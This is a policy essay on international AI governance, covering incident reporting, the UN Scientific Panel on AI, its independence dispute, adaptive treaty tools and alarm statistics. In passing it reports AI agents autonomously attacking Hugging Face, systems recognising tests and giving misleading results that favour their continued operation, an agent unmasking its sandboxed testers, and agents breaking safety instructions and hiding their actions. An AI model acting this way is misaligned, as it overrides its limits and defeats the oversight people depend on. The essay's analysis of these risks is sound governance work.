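The events of July 2026 are a good argument for a duty to report AI incidents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous attack had hit its systems. OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were responsible, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. The public first heard about the attack from the victim, and a smaller victim might not have noticed it. An MP then asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

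Every report should give the dates when the developer found the problem and when it told someone, since the delay is among the most useful things to compare between companies. The register should also include near misses, because they are more common than disasters and offer much the same lessons.

Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks probably did increase, but victims and investigators were also looking harder for signs of AI, so the totals need careful reading. The government inferred from the speed and nature of the activity that AI had enabled the attack on its pensions ministry, and this could turn out to be wrong. A register should therefore record how sure investigators are and let them change the entry.

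### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, developers fill in a questionnaire on how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, before the May 2026 update.

Because all participants answer the same questions, readers can compare a Japanese telecoms company with an American AI laboratory. But participation is voluntary, and the companies report on themselves. A regulator can do very little with an answer such as "we conduct extensive testing before release". It would be much more useful to give the number of testers, how many days they had and how many serious problems they found, which readers could also compare with the next year's answer. The framework is best suited to tracking how companies manage risk, and it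 can't replace incident reports, which have to arrive within days.

### Voluntary access, legal duties and confidential sharing

Britain's recent experience shows that voluntary access to AI models can work well but is fragile. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share anything. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from Britain until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic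 could withhold new AI models*).

Access resumed in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A forum can't follow a trend if the availability of evidence depends on relations between two governments.

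Legal duties are steadier. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. In Britain, the Commons business committee lists ten weaknesses, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses and the lack of powers to access models. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, adds that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent verification of safety claims.

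Laws also have weaknesses. They reach only companies that the country can punish or shut out of its market, and a company's lawyers will tend to supply only the minimum required. Laws also depend on enforcement. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose federal duties like those of California and New York and permanently override the states. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi warns that if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could.

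A trusted body that receives information confidentially can see evidence that companies would never publish and legislators wouldn't know to ask for. METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far, although Anthropic chose METR and controlled the redactions. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. The American government's voluntary accord may produce more evidence of this kind. Its signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Other governments will benefit only if some of the auditors' findings are shared outside the companies.

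The three methods suit different kinds of evidence. The law should require companies to report incidents and basic facts about safeguards, because companies have the strongest reasons to withhold these. Internal measurements, such as the speed of AI research, are better shared in confidence. Voluntary access remains useful for trying out new tests before the law requires them.

For a global forum, a trusted body could collect the same few numbers from each company every three months and publish only a range, such as that internal models' time horizons had doubled in "three to five months". It would have to be free to publish its conclusions even where it kept the evidence secret, and a second institute should be able to check its work. The hard part is finding a body that American companies, the Chinese government and the Group of 77 would all trust. The forum may need two or three bodies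 using the same method. Governments should decide separately, and in advance, what to do when the numbers pass a threshold.

### Models that recognise tests, and people the tests leave out

All of this assumes that an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The Panel reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising test environments and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its own research platform and had taken steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute and a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

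An agent that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during the test, or hide an ability it expects testers to object to. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but a dangerous ability that shows up in a test is still strong evidence that the system has it, because a system can hide a skill much more easily than it can fake one. Testers can make their environments more realistic and compare the results with samples of real use. Incident reports also help because they come from outside the laboratory.

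Tests also leave out most of the world's languages and many of its settings. According to the Panel, evaluation expertise and language data are concentrated where companies build AI, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. METR's software tasks do not measure whether a model gives safe medical advice in Hausa or refuses a dangerous request in Bengali. Testing in many languages is feasible, since members of the institutes' network, led by Singapore, tested models in ten languages in 2025, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The work needs native speakers who know the local law and customs, because questions translated from English often differ from what people would actually ask. The travel fund for the New York Dialogue would not pay for this work, but a few dozen test writers in Nairobi, Dhaka and Lima would cost far less than a summit.

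## Producing a scientific assessment that governments trust

Even with good tests in every major language, governments would argue about what the results mean. One study, for example, found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A minister could accurately cite the American study to argue for slowing automation, or the Danish data to argue for speeding it up.

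An assessment body compares the two findings and tries to explain why they differ, as the UN's Scientific Panel did in its first report, which the UN published in July 2026. The members took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so age may explain part of the difference. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that its work would help decision makers move from competing claims to shared facts. Here, the shared fact is only that young workers in one country seem to have lost ground, and nobody yet knows how much policy contributed.

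Governments will not accept even a modest conclusion unless they trust the people who wrote it. The table compares the Panel with the International AI Safety Report and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

| | Scientific Panel | Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The UN Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The chair assembles the writers, governments nominate advisers | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected bureau selects |
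| Who approves the text | The members | The writers | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Does it recommend policy? | No | No | No |
| How often it reports | Yearly, with briefs in between | About yearly, with shorter updates | Every six to seven years |

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members are from Africa.

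The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

All 40 members of the Panel serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. If all of them are replaced at once, the new Panel would have only a few months to write its first report. The resolution has no rule on whether members may serve again. The Assembly could avoid this problem by reappointing half of them for a shorter second term, so that later changes of membership happen in stages.

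### The appointment vote

The Panel's terms had passed by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 UN member states did not record a position.

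The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to return to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. This fits Washington's wider opposition to UN authority over AI. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative alleged that the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

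Changing the Panel's procedures would probably not satisfy the United States, which objects to the UN doing this work at all. Ukraine's complaint is about one person's interests, and published declarations of interest would let other governments judge it. The Assembly also voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject one candidate without opposing the other 39. Voting on each person separately would fix that, but it would also encourage governments to trade objections to each other's nationals.

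### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members had less than five months between their appointment and publication on 1 July. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and let everyone attend every group's meetings and read its drafts. They met once in person, in Madrid in April.

The Panel's main finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Anthropic later reported, in November, that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with the help of tools. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers'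 goodwill.

The members also found that power over AI is very concentrated. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

Benefiting from a model takes more than access to it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from preventable blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. The same software would do much less for a district with no eye clinic. On harms, the Panel reported that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women, and that researchers have linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

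The members acknowledged several limits. They covered only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and their mandate excludes military uses. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs, so the findings are least reliable for the countries that most need outside advice. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

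Ressa told governments that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. A government that assumes the document covers the full range of expert concern will therefore underestimate that concern. The document probably omits contested good news for the same reason, though Ressa did not mention that. The United Nations (2026) describes the document as a foundation for the Panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

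### Briefs between the reports

The Panel's first brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had become public just under ten weeks earlier. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members found three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the attack.

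The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The UN Innovation Network's later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the UN's innovation library listed on 20 November, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. Its main conclusion is that developing frontier models is only one way to benefit, and that applications built for a single task have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. The two briefs cover safety and capacity-building, the two priorities that divided the submissions to the Geneva Dialogue.

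Ten weeks is fast for an international scientific body, but Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel therefore published its most alarming finding so far in its least reviewed format, and in an advance unedited version. The members should return to this finding in the 2027 report, after experts outside the Panel have tried to find mistakes in the finding.

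### What line-by-line approval buys

The IPCC gives governments much more control. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve each line of the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the AI Panel, points out that reports take years as a result, and that climate politics has made approval steadily harder.

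A government that has approved a summary sentence by sentence finds it awkward to dismiss the science behind it. But approval can also remove inconvenient content. In Berlin in April 2014, governments reviewing the summary of a climate report removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. Approval also doesn't guarantee lasting acceptance. Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

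The delay alone rules this model out for AI. Even at the slower growth rate the Panel cited, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would increase more than a thousandfold in six years.

A simpler way to involve governments is to give them a few weeks to comment on a draft. The members would publish each comment with their answer, but would decide the final text themselves. Governments would have less ownership of the text than they do at the IPCC, but they could see how the members had answered their objections, and no government could delay publication.

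According to Oweke, developing countries argued for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and for more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the Panel to write its own. This arrangement protects the Panel from governments, but outsiders can't tell how it works unless the members publish what they decide. On the day of the appointment vote, Britain asked them to do so.

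### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it failed to show that the Panel was independent of either industry or states. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that readers have no way to check whether anyone has captured the Panel, though they do not allege that anyone has.

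Part of their case is about money and interests. The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money originally came from technology. But it gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of individual members' interests. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Those four could have a lot of influence on a chapter that a handful of members draft, even though the other 36 could outvote them.

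The co-chairs had already answered some of this when they briefed the General Assembly on 19 June. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, Ressa lists the safeguards: continuing disclosure of conflicts, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who may attend meetings or see documents. Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether states could filter what the Panel finds. The Panel has a fairly good answer to this, because the United Nations has since stated that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and the report itself affirms that the members had full discretion over its content.

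The Panel's members must declare their interests, but only insiders can read the declarations, so they don't reassure anyone else. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declaration forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish an itemised declaration for each member and to set up a committee that can make a member step aside. Since members already have to fill in the declarations, publishing them would take little extra work.

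The critics also accuse the Panel of hiding disagreement. Bengio described a final sign-off at which any member could have their dissent stated in the report, and nobody dissented. No single member had a veto. But this procedure is designed for someone who objects strongly to the report, and it would miss doubts that 15 members share about one paragraph. The IPCC attaches standard terms to its findings. For instance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. With a similar scale, the Panel could show which of its conclusions nearly everyone accepts and which had barely enough support to be included.

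Another charge is that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is partly fair. The report's chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, which is not a developer, but OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart, and the report doesn't disclose this. A short note on who funded each major piece of evidence would solve most of the problem.

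The complaint that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out everyday harms is weaker. Only two of the report's eight headline findings are mainly about advancing capabilities and AI agents. The others cover topics such as language, unequal capacity and children's rights, though some get only a page. The critics have a stronger case when they ask how the Panel ranked its topics, because it hasn't explained its method.

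Tucker and colleagues also want pooled funding, so that no donor's money goes to a particular output, and a firewall between the scientists and their secretariat. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, which has its own policy interests. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. A completely separate secretariat would need money that the UN doesn't have, but pooling donations should be possible straight away.

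Outside review would also help. The AI Policy Lab (2025), where the critics work, had proposed a scientific advisory board to oversee the Panel and review its work. Bengio told the Assembly that the members might set up a way to consult experts beyond the Panel.

### Evidence without recommendations

At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China, Kenya and the Philippines also hoped for recommendations. India endorsed the group's statement but then warned the Panel against prescribing policy, so developing countries disagree on this. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. Weighing preferences and values is the job of the Global Dialogue.

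The evidence for this argument is mixed so far. The United States voted against the Panel's members before they had published anything, so staying out of policy did not win over their main opponent. But experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel have all put their names to one report. They probably would not have done so if it had included recommendations on whether to restrict chip exports or license frontier models.

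The criticism that governments are left without guidance applies most strongly to countries with few experts. A large government can turn a finding about deceptive models into a testing rule, but a health ministry with two people working on AI may not know how to use it.

The Panel gives some advice anyway. The July report says that underserved languages need targeted investment and that national AI safety institutes may help. At the launch, Guterres added his own conclusion, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Readers therefore get policy hints without the comparison of costs and alternatives that a proper recommendation would include.

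The Panel could be much more useful to governments, without choosing for them, if it compared their options. For example, if the evidence showed it, the Panel could report that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports brings in more cases than a 15-day deadline but also more errors. A government could then choose according to its own priorities. Ressa mentioned that the members had discussed a brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work, and that brief would be a natural place to start. New York's 72-hour rule is too new for the comparison of deadlines to be ready by May. In the meantime, regional bodies and testing institutes could help small ministries apply the findings.

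### Two assessments, one chair

The Safety Report is older than the Panel and has no basis in a UN resolution. After the Bletchley summit, Bengio's team produced an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The team also published short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

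Britain asked the Panel in June how it would avoid duplicating this work. Ressa replied that the Safety Report had been an important source and that the Panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This reliance saves effort, but the two reports then can't confirm each other's conclusions. If both reports conclude that safeguards are inadequate, a sceptical government can fairly point out that one cites the other and that Bengio leads both.

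There are still good reasons to keep both. The Safety Report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers farming, schools and jobs, and its members have a mandate from the whole General Assembly. Keeping both also means that if one ended, the other could continue. The Assembly could change or end the Panel at the Global Digital Compact review, and the Safety Report depends on continued support from a few governments, above all Britain's.

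The Safety Report team could handle fast technical updates while the Panel concentrates on effects in different countries. Where both cover the same question, such as whether agents can evade monitoring, different people should lead the two chapters and work from the original studies. A joint page listing their disagreements would then be more useful to governments than another statement of consensus.

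### Getting the evidence to New York

The preliminary report came out five days before the Geneva Dialogue opened. South Korea had asked in June to see it early enough for delegations to prepare, but five days is hardly enough for a ministry to translate a technical report, let alone consult anyone. South Korea's ambassador, as a co-chair of the New York session, is now well placed to ask for more time. If the Panel published its next report by mid-March, governments would have about seven weeks to prepare.

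The Center on International Cooperation proposes that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for both their consultations and the structure of the session. They can do a lot of this under the existing rules:

- **Before choosing themes**, ask the Panel which of its findings have changed since July and where the evidence is still weak.
- **In February**, hold the next briefing for the General Assembly. The Panel may give up to two a year, and this one could take questions from the governments negotiating the "common understandings".
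- **In April**, circulate a two-page summary of the evidence for each theme, in all six UN languages.
- **At the session**, put Panel members in the thematic discussions to answer factual questions. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva session, was already exploring this last June.
- **Afterwards**, send the Panel the factual questions that delegates could not settle.

Incident reporting would make a good trial. Governments disagree about whether public reports help attackers, which is at least partly a question of fact. The September brief already discusses how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use incident reporting. The Panel could extend that work into a short comparison of public and confidential registers for governments to use in negotiations.

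Closer links also carry a risk, because a co-chair who picks the Panel's questions can influence its answers. The Panel should be free to refuse any request, and both sides should publish their correspondence. The co-chairs also shouldn't limit the agenda to subjects with plenty of evidence. Bengio told the Assembly that where research lags behind the technology, the size of the stakes should guide decisions. By that standard, AI agents that work around their safeguards belong on the New York agenda, even if the Panel has to say in its summary that very little is known about them.

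## Changing rules as the evidence changes

If AI agents that evade their safeguards reach the New York agenda, governments will have to decide how much to do about a problem that scientists barely understand. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this situation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but can't tell which changes it needs. By the time its harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Refiners and carmakers had built their products around it long before governments acted on the health risk.

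The Scientific Panel's "evidence dilemma" is the same problem, but it moves faster. The United Nations report calls it serious but "not insurmountable", and describes continuing to measure AI systems after their release as one remedy. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct.

AI companies and campaigners have mostly tried weaker measures. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies that kept options open or prepared for a fast reaction later, such as transparency laws. They had done so, he wrote, because nobody yet knew what form AI's effects would take, which made firmer policies hard to design. He now thought these policies were not enough. To react fast, governments also have to agree on a procedure in advance.

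### Five tools

Suppose governments agree in 2027 that developers must report serious incidents within 15 days. The same agreement could include five tools for changing that rule.

A scheduled review requires a named body to examine the rule by a fixed date and say whether governments should keep it, change it or drop it. The review clause should list the questions the body must answer, such as how many reports came late and whether anyone used them. Scheduled reviews suit rules whose effects take years to show. They fail when the reviewer publishes its findings and nobody has to respond, so the clause should also set a deadline for governments to reply.

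An expiry date, or sunset clause, puts the burden of renewal on those who want to keep the rule. That makes sense for a restriction adopted in a hurry, such as a ban on one kind of agent, but much less for a basic duty that everyone relies on. A 2015 American law that protects companies sharing information about cyber attacks had a ten-year limit. Both parties had supported the law, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down, and Congress revived it only in November.

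An adjustable annex separates the commitments that governments ratify from the details that will soon be out of date. The main text would require developers to report serious incidents, and the annex would define "serious" and set the deadline and the form. Civil aviation has worked this way since the 1940s. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can change a technical annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that can't comply has to tell the others how its practice differs. The six-annex roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij propose would need a procedure like this, at least for the annex on testing frontier models. The danger is that someone passes off a political choice as a technical detail. The main text should settle such choices, for example whether developers must report attacks on military networks.

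A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that starts a stated action. It needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to do the measuring, an action and a deadline. Triggers suit dangers that people can describe beforehand, such as an AI agent that breaks into a well-defended network without help. They also have a political advantage, because governments can argue about the threshold before anyone knows whose company will cross it first.

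A forum also needs emergency meetings, because triggers written in advance can't cover dangers that nobody has imagined. The rules should specify who can call a meeting, how soon it must take place and what it may decide. Requiring a request from 20 governments in at least three regions would be a reasonable compromise. If a single government could call a meeting, there would be too many, and if everyone had to agree, the country where an accident happened could block it.

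### Ozone and epidemics

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on international bodies from aviation to banking, concludes that deciding which functions AI governance needs matters more than deciding which institution it should copy. Two older agreements each have a function worth studying, one for how it revises rules and the other for how it handles emergencies.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, panels of experts report to governments at least every four years. Governments can then speed up cuts to a chemical that the treaty already controls by adopting an "adjustment". They try for consensus first, but if that fails, two thirds of the countries voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against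 it, about six months after the formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Governments have always reached consensus on adjustments, and the possibility of a vote probably helped.

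An AI agreement could use the same distinction between adjustments and amendments. Members might shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to three by adjustment, but letting inspectors into data centres would be an amendment and need fresh ratification. The double majority would also reassure developing countries that a few rich states couldn't rewrite the annex.

Governments accepted majority decisions on ozone because they had first ratified a treaty that fixed what the majority could decide. Neither the Global Dialogue nor the summits rest on such a treaty. Ozone-destroying chemicals are also easy to measure in tonnes, and industry found substitutes within a few years. Like those chemicals, AI has few producers, but dangerous capability has no comparable unit, and AI has no harmless substitute that does the same work.

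The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may threaten other countries. The director-general consults an emergency committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. Any temporary recommendations that follow don't bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

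This system has had trouble when experts disagree. In January 2020 the committee split over the new coronavirus, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later, after a second meeting. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox although more committee members opposed it than supported it. The system also had only one level of alert until September 2025, when amendments adopted by governments took effect and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency".

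An AI forum could copy the 24-hour notice, the standing list of experts and the automatic lapse. It should have more than two levels of alarm from the start. Getting the facts would be harder. A health ministry can test patients on its own territory, but the evidence about a misbehaving AI agent is usually on a company's servers, often in another country. The government of a country under attack may not even know that AI was involved. Requiring governments to notify each other therefore achieves little unless developers must also tell their governments.

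### Two AI laws that expect to change

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that number by a "delegated act", without a new law. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, and they can extend this to six. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough.

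The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's panel. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The Commission may then demand information and test the model. The experts can't impose measures themselves, which is a sensible division of labour.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ meets the EU threshold but not California's. Every year from 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply. The legislature doesn't have to act on the advice.

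A global forum could copy the Californian method more easily than the European one, because a yearly recommendation requires no new legal power. The UN's Scientific Panel isn't allowed to recommend policy, but the network of government testing institutes could write the recommendation. The European method depends on a legislature with authority over 27 countries and a market that developers don't want to lose. The UN could still imitate the qualified alert by letting its Panel formally tell governments that a development needs their attention by a certain date.

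### How often an alarm is right

A trigger can fail by missing a real danger or by reacting to a false one. The following example uses invented figures to show how the two errors trade off.

Suppose a dangerous change in AI has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in any quarter of a year. An indicator detects 90 per cent of such changes, and it also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet quarters. In 2,000 quarters there would be 100 dangerous changes, and the indicator would detect 90 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the 1,900 quiet quarters. Of its 185 alarms, 90 would be right, which is about 49 per cent. As a formula:

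*P*(danger | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

Quiet quarters are so much more common than dangerous ones that about half the warnings from an indicator that seems very accurate are false alarms.

If a second, independent indicator is added and the rule requires an alarm from both, the chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The chance of detection also falls, from 90 per cent to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. A rule that accepts an alarm from either indicator raises both chances.

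| What counts as an alarm | Dangerous changes detected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 49% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 99% | 35% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 81% | 94% |
| Both of two indicators with a correlation of 0.3 | 84% | 72% |

Real indicators are correlated, so the gain is smaller, as the last row shows. Two institutes may use the same tasks or rely on figures from the same company, so one mistake sets off both alarms. Two indicators can also miss the same problem, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one. Indicators that have little in common, such as a laboratory test and a count of incident reports from victims, make better pairs.

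The results also depend heavily on the assumption that dangerous changes occur in 5 per cent of quarters, and nobody knows the true figure. If it is 1 per cent, a single indicator's alarms are correct 15 per cent of the time, and if it is 20 per cent, they are correct 82 per cent of the time. Governments can record every alarm and what came of it, and after several years they would have at least a rough estimate.

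An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth responding to if the response costs little. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, a response is worthwhile when *p* times the damage it would prevent is greater than its cost. When *p* is 35 per cent, the response has to prevent damage worth about three times its cost. An expert brief on a serious danger easily passes that test, but a worldwide halt to the sale of a product might not.

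### From an alarm to a new rule

This is the argument for a response ladder, in which a forum responds to weak evidence with an easy step and takes more demanding steps as the evidence gets stronger. The deadlines below are also invented, but a forum could meet them.

| Step | What starts it | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert brief | Either indicator | The Scientific Panel publishes what it knows and how sure it is | 3 weeks after the alarm |
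| Special session | Both indicators, or a brief that confirms the danger | Governments meet online for a day and may issue advice that lapses after three months | 2 weeks after the brief |
| Revised annex | A double majority at the special session | The new definition or deadline takes effect unless a third of governments object | 90 days after the session |

The whole ladder takes 125 days, or about four months. At the faster rate the Panel cited, the length of tasks that agents can complete would double in that time. But without the ladder, a government that raised the problem just after a yearly meeting would wait almost a year before the next meeting could discuss it.

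If such deadlines had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, counting from the company's announcement on 16 July 2026, the brief would have been due on 6 August, the session by 20 August and the revised annex by 18 November. The Panel's actual brief came out on 21 September. A brief written by 6 August would have lacked some of the best evidence, because METR didn't publish its investigation of the attack until 26 August. The Panel would have had to say that it didn't know why the agents had acted as they did, and governments would have had to meet without that information.

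The escalation process should also stop if the brief shows that the alarm was false, and the Panel should publish its reasons. Otherwise, people who raise alarms will be reluctant to admit mistakes, and governments will stop coming to the sessions.

### Objections to adaptive rules

Adaptation can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The EU was due to start applying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. Brookings reports that it postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a fair reason, but the delay leaves applicants whom the software wrongly rejects without the protection of those duties in the meantime.

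Companies have loosened their own rules in a similar way. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI set conditions for doing this, including that it would disclose the change publicly. Even so, if several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

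The European example is weaker evidence against adaptive governance than it seems, because the EU delayed the duties through ordinary legislation, which can weaken a rigid law too. Some loosening is also right, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more ordinary models and regulators waste time on them. The best safeguard is to make loosening slower than tightening. Governments could be allowed to tighten an annex in 90 days, but required to publish an assessment and give a year's notice before relaxing it.

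Firms can also game a threshold once they know where it is. A developer can stop a training run just below 10²⁵ calculations, or use more computing power on each answer instead of on training. Written requirements are no harder to game. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another. A company may have a good-faith reason to keep two documents, such as wanting its own policy to go further than the law, but a regulator should ask which one its staff use.

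Thresholds that developers set for themselves are the easiest to game, and the Panel found that companies' limits on deployment still lack standard tests and outside verification. A public body can make gaming harder by using several indicators, keeping some tests secret and reserving the right to act on a dangerous model that falls below every threshold. That right gives officials more discretion, which also draws complaints.

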